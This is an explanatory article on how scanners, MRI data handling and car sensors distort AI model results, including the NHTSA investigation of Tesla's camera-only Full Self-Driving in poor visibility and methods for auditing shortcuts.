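In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) took breast tumour slides from 384 patients at one Stockholm hospital and scanned each slide on five machines from three manufacturers. Two of the machines were the same model, which provided a check. The researchers also rescaled the images to the same resolution so that magnification could not account for any differences.

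They passed the images through 14 encoders and first tested whether each encoder could match slides across scanners. For each slide from one scanner, they looked for the most similar encoding among the 384 slides from another. Guessing would find the right slide 0.3 per cent of the time. Between a Philips scanner and a small Grundium one, CONCHv1.5 found the right slide 81.8 per cent of the time and Phikon-v2 only 25.8 per cent. Between the two scanners of the same model, nearly every match was correct, although the encodings from Virchow, another of the encoders, differed subtly even there.

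An encoder can give similar encodings to scans of the same slide from different scanners without being robust. An ordinary ResNet trained on everyday photographs had the smallest distances of all between these encodings, but it was poor at finding the right slide because it gave similar encodings to all the slides, whatever the scanner or patient.

Size and age did not predict robustness to scanners. Virchow2, the only encoder to score above 1 in the earlier hospital study, was among the weakest here, despite being trained on 3.1 million slides. But PathoROB found that encoders trained on more data tended to be more robust. The results may differ because a larger collection covers more laboratories and stains but not necessarily more scanners. In both studies, models trained on images and text together did well. Thiringer and colleagues attribute this to varied training material, since CONCH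 learned from more than a million images and captions in medical publications.

They then trained small models on top of each encoder, using TCGA slides, to predict the tumour's grade and three routine markers that guide breast cancer treatment. The AUC was broadly similar on all five scanners, though somewhat lower for grade on the small Grundium. A developer who checked only the AUC would probably conclude that the scanner hardly mattered.

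The individual predictions were less stable. The researchers used Fleiss' kappa to measure how consistently a model gave a patient the same label across all five scanners, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the encoder and the task. For most pairs of scanners, the predicted probabilities for the same slides were also systematically higher on one scanner than on the other.

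### Why a stable AUC can hide a change in diagnosis

The AUC is the probability that a random positive case's score, s₊, is higher than a random negative case's score, s₋. Suppose a new scanner changes every score s to g(s) but preserves the order of the scores. Then g(s₊) > g(s₋) exactly when s₊ > s₋, so the AUC stays the same. But doctors act on an operating threshold, the score above which an output counts as a positive finding, and the same threshold can now flag more or fewer patients.

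In an invented example, a model scores ten tumours for the chance that each is high-grade, and a score of 0.50 or more counts as positive. Scanner B lowers every score by 0.15.

| | Scores on scanner A | Scores on scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| Five high-grade tumours | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.52 | 0.75, 0.65, 0.55, 0.45, 0.37 |
| Five low-grade tumours | 0.55, 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 |

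On both scanners, the high-grade tumour has the higher score in 24 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.96. On scanner A, the model detects all five high-grade tumours and raises one false alarm. On scanner B, it detects three and raises none, so its sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects, falls from 100 to 60 per cent. A threshold of 0.35 on scanner B would restore the original result, but the hospital could not tell from the model's output that it needed one.

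Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) found a real case of this in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*. Pathologists count dividing cells, called mitotic figures, to judge how fast a tumour is growing. A large encoder is too slow to check every candidate cell on a slide, so the researchers trained small networks to imitate large ones. They used images of 150 breast cancers from three scanners, training on two scanners at a time and testing on the third.

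On images from one of the unfamiliar scanners, a small network labelled 21 per cent of the cells as dividing when the true figure was 35 per cent, so it missed at least two in five of the dividing cells.

Imitating the large models improved the small network's AUC from 0.872 to between 0.879 and 0.894. It barely changed F1, which depends on the threshold because it counts both missed cells and false alarms. For the network that imitated the best large model, adding the same constant to every score raised F1 from 0.725 to 0.762. Adding a constant doesn't change the ranking, so this gain came only from correcting the threshold. The large model still reached 0.814, so the small network had other weaknesses too.

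These results cover one kind of cell in one organ. Thiringer and colleagues do not report how many patients would have received a different treatment, and their models predicted markers that laboratories normally measure directly. Still, Gao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that sensitivity at a fixed threshold differs between scanners.

Scanner differences can also have much larger effects than a shift in the threshold. Before pathology had foundation models, *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) trained a standard detector of dividing cells on images of breast tumours from four scanners. F1 averaged 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner, and 0.325 when the training images came from one different scanner. A common statistical measure of how far two sets of images differ did not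 reflect these losses. A classifier's ability to tell two scanners apart is therefore a poor predictor of how badly a detector will fail when moved between them.

Carloni and colleagues point out that the choice of scanner is partly regional. Leica and Philips lead in America, Hamamatsu dominates in Asia, and 3DHistech competes with Leica in Europe. They scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six machines and compared models that predict a mutation in the gene EGFR, which helps doctors choose a drug. The outputs for a single specimen typically varied between scanners by 32 to 45 per cent of their average size. That figure probably overstates the effect on decisions, because the outputs centre on zero and the percentage becomes very large when the prediction is uncertain. But if a model works worse on one company's scanner, the patients affected will live mostly in regions where that scanner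 is common.

### Subtle data crimes in MRI

In the cases so far, the equipment affected the image a model received. In MRI, it can also affect the reference answer researchers use to score the model.

An MRI scanner measures how strongly the body's signal contains each of many wave patterns, from broad ones that carry the overall shape to fine ones that carry detail. These measurements form a grid called k-space, with the broad patterns in the middle, and a Fourier transform turns the grid into an image. Scans are slow because the machine collects the measurements bit by bit. To shorten scans, engineers skip many measurements and use an algorithm to reconstruct the image from the rest.

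Developing an algorithm that reconstructs MRI images from incomplete measurements takes thousands of complete scans. Few public databases contain the raw measurements, known as k-space data, but many contain finished images. Researchers therefore often apply a Fourier transform to finished images to create artificial measurements, delete most of them and test how well an algorithm recovers the image. In *Subtle Data Crimes*, Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2021) show how this makes algorithms look better than they are. The title refers to "inverse crime", an older term for testing an algorithm on simulated data that suit its assumptions.

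The problem begins with a feature of commercial scanners called zero-padding:

1. The scanner measures a grid of, for instance, 256 by 256 points. To make the image look smoother, it surrounds them with zeros to form a grid of 512 by 512. The real measurements now occupy only the middle quarter.
2. The scanner makes an image from the padded grid, combines the signals of its several antennas and stores the result.
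3. A researcher downloads the image and converts it back into k-space. Because combining the antennas changed the numbers, the outer area is no longer exactly zero, so the whole grid looks like real data.
4. The researcher simulates a scan that is six times faster by keeping 17 per cent of the points. The usual method keeps more points near the middle, where the broad patterns are.
5. The middle is also where all the real measurements are, so the algorithm receives a much larger share of them than 17 per cent.

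Shimron and colleagues found that, with the doubled grid many scanners use by default, the algorithm actually received 24 per cent of the measured data when the sampling slightly favoured the middle of the grid and 38 per cent when it strongly favoured it. A researcher would report a scan six times as fast, but the algorithm would in effect have reconstructed scans only 4.1 or 2.6 times as fast.

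To measure the benefit, researchers processed raw knee scans in several ways, producing versions of the same 2,971 images, and trained and tested three kinds of algorithm on each version. Doubling the grid reduced the error by 26 to 42 per cent. Under the two ways of sampling, the error fell by 38 and 41 per cent for a deep learning method, and by 26 and 34 per cent for compressed sensing, an older method that relies on a mathematical assumption about images instead of a trained network. The fault therefore lies in the test and would mislead researchers about almost any algorithm.

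JPEG storage has a similar effect for a different reason. Compression removes fine detail, which is also the hardest part of an image for an algorithm to recover from an incomplete scan. If x is the original image and P(x) the compressed copy in the database, the researcher compares the algorithm's result r with P(x). The error that matters to a patient is the difference between r and x, and it satisfies

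|r − x| ≤ |r − P(x)| + |P(x) − x|

The test measures only the first term on the right. As compression removes more detail, that term becomes easier to make small, while the second term grows unmeasured. In one example, compression at JPEG quality 75 lowered the measured error by 30 per cent, although the images looked the same to the eye. At lower qualities, the error kept falling even as the images became visibly worse.

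Shimron and colleagues created these conditions deliberately, so their percentages do not show how many published results are wrong. They did find signs of zero-padding in images from existing public databases. A hospital that adopts a faster scan based on such a test could lose small details, such as a tear in the knee, that looked sharp in the published images.

### When models do generalise, and when a cue is real

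*The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) found that a change of scanner reduced model performance in 11 of 14 combinations of dataset, task and scanners. On average, the losses were greatest for MRI, moderate for X-rays and minimal for CT. The paper suggests that this is because the three types of image depend on scanner settings to different degrees. CT has an advantage because every scanner reports values on the same Hounsfield scale, while the brightness of an ordinary MRI image has no standard unit.

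In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, Chai and colleagues tested seven models on sarcomas, a rare and varied group of tumours. They describe three of them (UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN) as encouragingly robust to changes of stain and scanner, particularly after a few slides with varied stains were added to the training data. Virchow did poorly in the Stockholm study, but that study judged the encodings as well as the final predictions. Thiringer and colleagues also found that training a model on a specific task partly compensated for differences between scanners.

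Some cues that look like shortcuts carry real medical information. One such cue is the presence of another disease. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used their tool of the same name to add one disease at a time to existing chest X-rays of people with no findings. Every model they tested changed its predictions for other diseases. Adding a lung mass, for example, raised the predictions of Ark+, a foundation model for chest X-rays, for every other disease by 20 to 58 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

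Cooke and colleagues regard this as a shortcut, in which the models have learned that a person with one disease probably has others. This is often true, since pneumonia is common in people with lung cancer and fluid in the lungs usually comes with an enlarged heart. The editing tool had learned the same links. When it was used to add another disease, it also enlarged the heart in 35 to 50 per cent of X-rays for most diseases, and in 92 per cent for fluid in the lungs. A model that then reported an enlarged heart would sometimes have been right, so the experiment somewhat overstates the problem. Predicting a hernia because there is fluid in the lungs is harder to defend.

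Training a model on the edited X-rays largely removed the habit but sometimes overcorrected. Each edited X-ray contained only one added disease, so the new model tended to underestimate a disease when another was present.

Badgeley and colleagues argue that even a medically valid cue can mislead the doctor who uses the model. In an invented example, a doctor knows that a patient is 85 and has had a fall, which raises the odds of a hip fracture from 1:9 to 1:1 (50 per cent). The model has learned to recognise old age from the X-ray and little else, so it also reports that the odds are nine times higher than usual. If the doctor treats this as new evidence about the bone, the patient's age is counted twice and the odds become 9:1 (90 per cent).

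## What can a driving system's sensors miss, and does the system notice?

A car on a motorway covers about 30 metres every second, so its software has to act on whatever its sensors deliver. Most driving systems combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves. Any of these can miss a vehicle ahead. It is more dangerous when the system also fails to detect that its view has become too poor to find one. The US road safety regulator is investigating this second failure in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which relies on cameras alone and drives the car while a human supervises.

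### Cameras: glare, fog and flickering lights

Low sun saturates the part of a camera's image around it, and some of its light scatters off dirt on the windscreen or inside the lens and spreads over the rest of the sensor. Suppose a dark lorry sends 1,000 photons to each pixel and the road beside it sends 1,200. The difference is about six times the photon noise. If scattered sunlight adds 9,000 photons to every pixel, the difference is still 200, but the noise triples to about 100. Software can subtract the haze but not the added noise, so the lorry is harder to see. If each photodiode holds only 10,000 electrons, the lorry and the road both saturate and the difference disappears.

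Fog scatters light away from the line between an object and the camera, and adds a glow of its own. An object's contrast C falls with distance d as

C(d) = C(0) e^(−βd)

where β measures how dense the fog is. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which about 5 per cent of a light beam remains, so β is roughly 3 divided by the visibility. When visibility is 100 metres, a car 50 metres away keeps 22 per cent of its contrast and a car 150 metres away keeps about 1 per cent. In an 8-bit picture, that is three brightness levels at most. A model could learn to detect the nearer car despite the fog, but noise and rounding will usually hide the farther one.

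A flickering LED traffic light can seem to blink slowly because of aliasing, and it can also look dark in some frames. Suppose a red light pulses 100 times a second and is lit for 3 milliseconds of each 10-millisecond cycle. With a 1-millisecond exposure, which a camera might use in bright daylight, only 40 per cent of frames overlap the lit period, and the light looks dark in the rest. A 10-millisecond exposure always overlaps the lit period but collects ten times as much light, which makes clipping more likely.

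Many cameras read a frame row by row, which distorts moving objects. This effect, called rolling shutter, is larger for objects that fill more rows. If a frame takes 20 milliseconds to read, a van that fills its height and crosses at 20 metres a second moves 40 centimetres between the first row and the last, so it appears to lean. For a distant van that fills a tenth of the rows, the lean is only 4 centimetres. Software that knows when the camera read each row can correct most of this.

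### Lidar: dark surfaces, mirrors and dust

Lidar supplies its own light, so it works at night. It sends out infrared pulses and times the echoes. If an echo returns after t seconds, the object is ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. For a surface wider than the beam, the strength of the echo is proportional to

ρ e^(−2βd) / d²

Here ρ is the share of the light that the surface reflects back. The fog term has a factor of two because the pulse crosses the fog twice. Fog droplets are larger than the wavelengths of both visible light and lidar's infrared, so β is about the same for both.

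Suppose that in clear air a lidar can detect a white van, which reflects 80 per cent of the light, up to 250 metres away. A black car that reflects 5 per cent returns a sixteenth as much light from the same distance, so the lidar can detect it only up to about 62 metres away. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, the formula gives ranges of about 52 metres for the van and 27 for the car. Real ranges may be shorter, because fog near the lidar also reflects some of the pulse straight back.

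Mirror-like surfaces can cause missing or false lidar points. A polished panel may deflect the whole pulse away from the lidar, which then records nothing there. Sometimes the pulse bounces off the panel to another object and comes back by the same route. The lidar then places that object behind the panel, because it calculates position as if the light had travelled in a straight line. Raindrops, spray and dust also produce echoes. Software can discard many of these false points because they change from one scan to the next, but a dense dust cloud can look solid.

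### Radar: coarse angles and stationary objects

Car radar uses a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so fog barely weakens it, but it is poor at separating objects by direction. A set of antennas of width D can separate two objects at the same distance and speed only if the angle between them is larger than about λ/D, where λ is the wavelength. For a set 10 centimetres wide, this is 0.04 radians, or 4 metres at a distance of 100 metres, which is wider than a traffic lane. A lorry stopped in the lane and another on the hard shoulder can therefore merge into one echo. At the same distance, each pixel of a camera with 1,280 pixels across a 50-degree view covers 7 centimetres.

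Radar measures an object's speed from the change in the echo's frequency, which is 2v/λ for an object approaching at speed v and a radar wavelength λ. From a moving car, a stopped lorry approaches at the same speed as every bridge, sign and drain cover ahead. A radar that measures height poorly may be unable to distinguish the lorry from a bridge above it. Designers have often made the software ignore objects that never moved, so that the car doesn't brake for every bridge. In those systems, the radar records the stopped lorry but the software discards it. Reflections off a guard rail can also make radar detect vehicles that don't exist.

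Fortune (2024) reported that the regulator spent three years investigating crashes in which Teslas using the older Autopilot system hit emergency vehicles and other vehicles parked on highways, many with their warning lights flashing. Some of the Teslas probably had radar, since Tesla didn't start removing it until 2021. But the investigation led to a recall that strengthened the checks on drivers' attention, so we can't tell from it how much the radar filter contributed.

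### Not seeing, and not knowing it

Suppose that, on a certain stretch of road, there is a vehicle close ahead 10 per cent of the time. In clear weather the system detects it 99 per cent of the time, and it never reports a vehicle that isn't there. If it reports an empty road, the chance that a vehicle is there anyway is

0.1 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9) = 0.1 per cent

Now suppose that glare reduces detection to 20 per cent. The same report of an empty road leaves a chance of

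0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) = 8 per cent

If the system detects the glare, it can treat its reading of an empty road as unreliable, slow down and alert the driver. Otherwise, it will continue as if the chance were 0.1 per cent. To detect the glare, it needs a separate estimate of how well its sensors are working, which engineers call degradation detection.

That estimate has to come early. At 30 metres a second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 109 metres to stop. If fog hides a stopped car until it is 60 metres away, a warning at that moment comes too late to prevent the crash. The system has to recognise the fog before the car appears and slow to about 20 metres a second, from which a driver could stop within 60 metres.

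Recognising fog or glare in an image is a classification task, so the system needs a threshold for raising an alarm. A low threshold produces more false alarms, which drivers may learn to ignore. If the car also slows down or stops by itself, a false alarm creates a new danger. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in the US involving Teslas that were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops, so no public evidence links them to the cameras.

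### The investigation of Full Self-Driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024. It had received four reports of Teslas crashing with FSD engaged after entering sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which Transport Topics describes as a possible basis for seeking a recall. The table compares the summaries NHTSA wrote when it opened each stage.

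| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, estimated | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Alleged defect | The system's controls do not react appropriately to reduced visibility | The system does not detect that its vision has degraded and warn the driver appropriately |

Between 2024 and 2026, NHTSA's question shifted from how the car reacts to poor visibility to whether it recognises poor visibility at all.

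Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021 and developed a degradation detection system at the same time. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes under review that system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. NHTSA learned of more such crashes from Tesla's answers, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

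The fatal crash in the summary happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it under the agency's standing order on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Tesla did not claim that the update would have prevented those three, and its analysis implies that the update would have made no difference to the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

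The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. If a company searches its records for crashes in which the car detected poor visibility, it will miss those in which the car failed to detect it. The agency's later definition of a relevant crash also covers cases where only a subsequent review or a customer's complaint identified the poor visibility. NHTSA is analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

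### What "direct photon counting" could recover

On Tesla's results call in April 2025, an analyst asked about sun glare, fog and dust. Elon Musk, the chief executive, replied that glare "does not blind the camera". According to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, he said that an ordinary image signal processor adds noise and makes pictures taken towards the sun look washed out, and that Tesla's software bypasses it and uses a "direct photon count". He said this lets a Tesla drive almost straight at the sun, see in near-total darkness, and see in fog probably slightly better than the average person.

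Raw sensor readings can preserve detail that the processor would discard, but they cannot undo clipping. A shorter exposure might prevent it. Raw readings also include the photons added by scattered sunlight, along with their noise. Fog reduces contrast before the light reaches the car, so raw data help only to the extent that they preserve faint differences better than the processed image does.

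In its closing summary of the first phase, NHTSA notes that Tesla had publicly called photon counting a breakthrough that eliminates degradation from glare. The finding about three of the nine crashes concerns the update to the warning system, not photon counting. NHTSA gives no estimate of how photon counting would have affected any of the nine.

Photon counting could also disturb the warning system, because a new kind of input can shift a degradation detector's scores relative to its threshold, as a new scanner shifted the tumour scores. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether it adjusted any of these thresholds because of photon counting.

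### The July 2026 information request

NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests on 2 July 2026 in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with a deadline of 12 August. Several cover basic facts that an outsider would need to judge the system, including how far away FSD can detect an object, and how far away it can classify one, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. NHTSA also asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to issue an alert and to switch itself off. Tesla has to list any poor conditions that the system cannot recognise at all.

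NHTSA has asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare or dust it used to train the software that detects degraded vision, and how often that software produced true and false positives and negatives. The agency also asked about changes Tesla made to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking, including any resulting rise in missed detections. Those records would show which errors Tesla chose to accept when it set the detection threshold.

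NHTSA also wants the studies behind Tesla's 2024 decision to change the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime. A softer alert matters because the driver is the only backup when the cameras fail. The agency had raised the same worry in 2025, when the head of its defects office objected by email to a feature that might promote FSD to drowsy drivers (Topka, 2025). In its 2026 letter, NHTSA also lists 15 public statements and asks whether each one implies more capability than the system has. They include Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", a reply to a post whose video described FSD as struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

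The request that drew the most attention concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had given it to NHTSA earlier in the investigation, and the agency considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers in *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) that the document almost certainly shows radar catching situations that cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess from the title, but the contents are not public, and the title doesn't specify which radar or conditions Tesla had studied.

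An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek. By early December 2026, there were no news reports of either outcome or of Tesla's reply.

### One kind of sensor or several

Musk wrote in an August 2025 post that "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention" (Electrek, 2025). He asked which sensor takes precedence when lidar or radar disagrees with the cameras, and said that Tesla had turned off the radars in its cars to make them safer.

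In principle, a second sensor cannot reduce the information available, because an ideal system could ignore it. Musk's argument applies to real software that trusts the wrong sensor. Suppose a camera estimates the distance to a lorry with a typical error of 3 metres and a radar with an error of 1 metre. If the errors are independent, the best combination weights each reading by the inverse of its squared error. The camera then gets a weight of 0.1 and the radar 0.9, and the combined error is

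√((0.1 × 3)² + (0.9 × 1)²) = 0.95 metres

This is slightly better than the radar alone. Then the car turns towards the sun and the camera's error rises to 30 metres. If the software keeps the old weights, the combined error is

√((0.1 × 30)² + (0.9 × 1)²) = 3.1 metres

The car would now do better with the radar alone, so contention is a real problem. It arises here because the software did not detect that the camera had degraded. If it had detected this and cut the camera's weight almost to zero, the error would have stayed at about 1 metre. A camera-only car also needs to detect degradation, but it has less evidence, since most of it has to come from the cameras themselves.

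Musk's private view was less absolute. In messages to the editor of Electrek, he conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". He said no such radar existed when Tesla made its decision, and that with ordinary radar, "vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise". The editor pointed him to high-resolution radars that were already available, but Musk did not address that point. According to Electrek, Tesla engineers had reportedly warned Musk before the change that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

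Cost and data are also arguments for using only cameras. On the 2025 call, Musk called Tesla's bet "a pure AI solution with cameras" and said a Tesla costs 20 to 25 per cent as much as a car from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. Cheaper cars allow a larger fleet, which provides more driving to learn from. Tesla has said that its fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter". NHTSA has questioned this statement, among others.

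Fleet data can help a driving system detect obscured objects. When a car gets close enough for its cameras to make out a lorry in fog, Tesla could use the later frames to label the earlier ones and train the model to detect the lorry from fainter traces. But more recordings from the same cameras can't supply information those cameras never captured, whereas another type of sensor could.

Waymo's cars carry lidar, radar and cameras. In *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs the company's onboard engineering, calls lidar and radar important to safety "under all conditions". The idea is that when sensors have different weaknesses, one can detect what another misses. If a camera misses 2 per cent of stopped vehicles and a lidar misses 5 per cent, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss only 0.1 per cent of those vehicles.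 In glare or darkness, cameras and lidar fail for largely different reasons. In fog they tend to fail together because both depend on light, so most of the protection would have to come from radar.

The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. According to Contrary Research, Waymo showed examples in May 2025 of its full set of sensors helping its cars avoid pedestrians, but companies naturally pick their best examples. Musk supported his argument by saying that Waymo's cars can't drive on highways, but Futurism pointed out that Waymo was already testing them there. The nine Tesla crashes happened in conditions where cameras should be weakest, which counts against relying on cameras alone. But they don't show how often a car with radar or lidar would have crashed in the same places, and a radar that ignored stationary objects might have missed some of the same vehicles.

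Crash rates would be more useful than individual cases. Tesla says that FSD is far safer than a human driver, but Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, called the analysis behind that claim weak and misleading. NHTSA has asked for the monthly mileage of Tesla's cars in each driving mode since July 2024, which would allow it to calculate a crash rate for FSD as a whole, but not separate rates for glare, fog or dust. It has also asked for any tests in poor visibility that Tesla ran before and after it switched to cameras alone, which might provide the closest thing to a direct comparison.

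## How can these effects be found, reduced or allowed for?

The basic way to find out how equipment affects a model is to change one step of the capture chain while the thing recorded stays the same. Apart from random variation, any change in the model's answers must then come from that step.

### An audit, step by step

The audit starts with a record of each item's capture chain, which covers the device, its software and settings, the bit depth, the sampling rate, and every later export, resizing and compression. Metadata are a useful start but can be wrong. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, checked the records of 22,274 chest X-rays. The field meant to name the direction of the view did so for only 56.5 per cent of them, and in 2.9 per cent of those cases the entry would have labelled a side view as a frontal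 one.

A second check is to examine the files themselves. A 16-bit image that contains at most 256 different values has probably passed through an 8-bit file. A song stored at 44,100 readings a second with no sound above 4,000 hertz probably came from a recording made at 8,000 readings a second.

Next, the auditor measures how well the settings alone predict the label. Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, studied 460 MRI examinations from three scanners, each labelled with the patient's stage of liver scarring. Cirrhosis, the last stage, accounted for 38, 61 and 52 per cent of the examinations on the three scanners. A rule that gives the more common answer for each scanner, cirrhosis or no cirrhosis, is right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for always answering "cirrhosis". The scanner is a modest clue here, much weaker than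 the hospital was in the pneumonia X-rays.

An auditor can test for these effects by re-encoding the same items, for example by saving every picture at one JPEG setting or rounding 12-bit files to 8 bits, and counting how many of the model's answers change. Comparing accuracy alone can miss the effect, because accuracy stays the same if as many answers go from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

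Re-encoding tests only the steps that software can repeat. To test the sensor and its processing, an auditor can record the same objects with two devices and compare the model's answers. Recording some objects twice with the same device shows how much the answers vary even when the device doesn't change.

An auditor can also test a model on images with the content removed, for example by covering the object or leaving only the border of the picture. If the model still does better than chance, it is using something other than the object. Selby and colleagues trained a network to recognise frontal chest X-rays, many of which carried text markers. The network became significantly less accurate when their software removed the text, while networks trained on cleaned images did well.

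In this invented example, a factory trains a model to find faulty welds in photographs. Camera A is at a station for suspect parts, where 80 per cent of the welds are faulty. Camera B is on the main line, where 20 per cent are faulty. The test set has 500 photos from each camera.

| Test (invented figures) | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test on all 1,000 photos | 90% right |
| Rule that calls every photo from camera A faulty and every photo from camera B sound | 80% right |
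| Same photos, all re-saved at one JPEG setting | 3% of answers change |
| Weld covered by a grey box | 78% right |
| 100 welds, half of them faulty, photographed with both cameras | Answers differ for 40 welds, and camera A's photo is the one called faulty every time |

The model beats the camera rule, so it has learned something about welds. But it is also right 78 per cent of the time when no weld is visible, so it is using something else in the pictures, possibly the background, since the two stations look different. If both cameras took the paired photos in the same place, only the camera differs, so the pairs show whether the camera affects the model's answers. If it had no effect, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. Chance could easily produce six out of ten in one direction, but not 40 out of 40. JPEG settings explain little of the effect.

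Splitting the ordinary test by camera shows how this could affect the factory. Suppose the model finds 392 of the 400 faulty welds from camera A but only 58 of the 100 from camera B. If the factory moved camera B to the station for suspect parts, the model would miss 42 per cent of the faulty welds there.

### Testing on a device that was not in the training data

Leaving one device out of training can expose problems that nobody thought to look for. Pritha and colleagues compared a neural network with a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) that used 198 measurements of each liver. In the usual test, pooled cross-validation, they split the patients into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, so every scanner appeared in the training data.

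On one scanner, B2, the forest detected cirrhosis with an AUC of 0.726 in the pooled test. When the researchers trained it only on the other two scanners, its AUC on B2 was 0.171, so it usually ranked a patient with cirrhosis below one without.

The researchers traced the gap to a bug. In 115 of the 460 examinations, their software had cropped the image outside the liver, and 189 of the 198 measurements had defaulted to zero. Of the affected patients, 74 of the 93 on the first two scanners had cirrhosis, compared with none of the 22 on B2. A forest trained without B2 could therefore learn that zeros mean cirrhosis, which was the opposite of the truth on B2. The pooled test hid the problem because its training data included affected patients from B2. After the researchers fixed the bug, the AUC on B2 was 0.568 in the pooled test and 0.519 with B2 left out of training, so the original pooled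 score had come partly from the bug.

They then deliberately damaged the measurements in 24 ways and scored the forest by its C index, the share of pairs of patients on the same scanner that it ranked correctly by severity (0.5 is chance). The pooled score never changed by more than 0.013, but the score on a scanner left out of training fell by as much as 0.090.

The study used only three scanners, and even this test was not fully independent because the researchers had used B2 to guide earlier development. Leaving a device out also can't reveal a cue that works equally well on every device.

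### Automated searches for shortcuts

Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, offer free software that runs more than 20 detection methods on a model's encodings. It looks for cases where

I(E; A | Y) > 0

Here E is the encoding, A is an attribute such as sex or scanner, and Y is the diagnosis. Conditioning on Y matters because if a disease is more common among patients imaged on one scanner, the encodings will differ between scanners even if the equipment itself has no effect on them.

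Cajas and colleagues tested 12 of the methods on artificial encodings that contained no shortcut, and three of the methods reported one every time. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed the false alarms, but weak shortcuts then go unnoticed. When the researchers planted a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, only five methods detected it, presumably including the three that always report a shortcut.

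On chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, six to eight of 13 methods detected the patient's sex in the encodings. Without the three unreliable methods, the count was three to five out of ten, which is much weaker evidence. The X-ray tests covered sex, age and race, but not the scanner.

A trace of the scanner in the encoding also does not show that a model will fail. Pritha and colleagues compared 13 encodings and found no reliable link between how easily a classifier could identify the scanner and how well the model ranked patients on a new scanner. Comparing the scanner's influence with the tissue's seems more useful. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) does this for 20 encoders, and its measure predicted how much a planted shortcut would hurt a classifier's performance. At hospitals absent from the training data, the rank correlations were 0.64,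 0.85 and 0.77 on three sets of slides, somewhat lower than at hospitals in the training data.

### Matching and randomising formats

The simplest remedy is to put every class into the same format, so that the model can't use the format to predict the label. This helped the detectors of AI-generated pictures that had learned to recognise JPEGs. But every file then has to match the lowest-quality ones. If half the X-rays exist only in 8 bits, the developer has to round the other half to 8 bits too. Converting the files also can't remove traces of earlier compression.

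Randomising the settings keeps more detail. Each time a training picture comes up, the developer gives it a new random setting, regardless of its class. The setting then gives no clue to the label, and the model learns answers that hold across settings. This works only for steps that software can imitate well.

Random changes of colour and blur made encoders of photographs less sensitive to the camera, but Pritha and colleagues did not have similar success with MRI. When they varied the brightness, blur and noise of their training scans, the neural network's C index on new scanners fell from 0.646 to 0.609, a drop that could be due to chance. An adversarial layer that made the scanner harder to identify left the C index almost unchanged, at 0.640.

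### Subtracting the scanner from an encoding

A developer who cannot retrain an encoder can still correct its output. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, plotted the encodings of 225 pieces of one bowel tumour, each scanned on seven machines. The points formed a cloud of similar shape for each scanner, but in a different position. This suggests that the scanner adds nearly the same offset to every encoding:

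z = f(tissue) + b(scanner)

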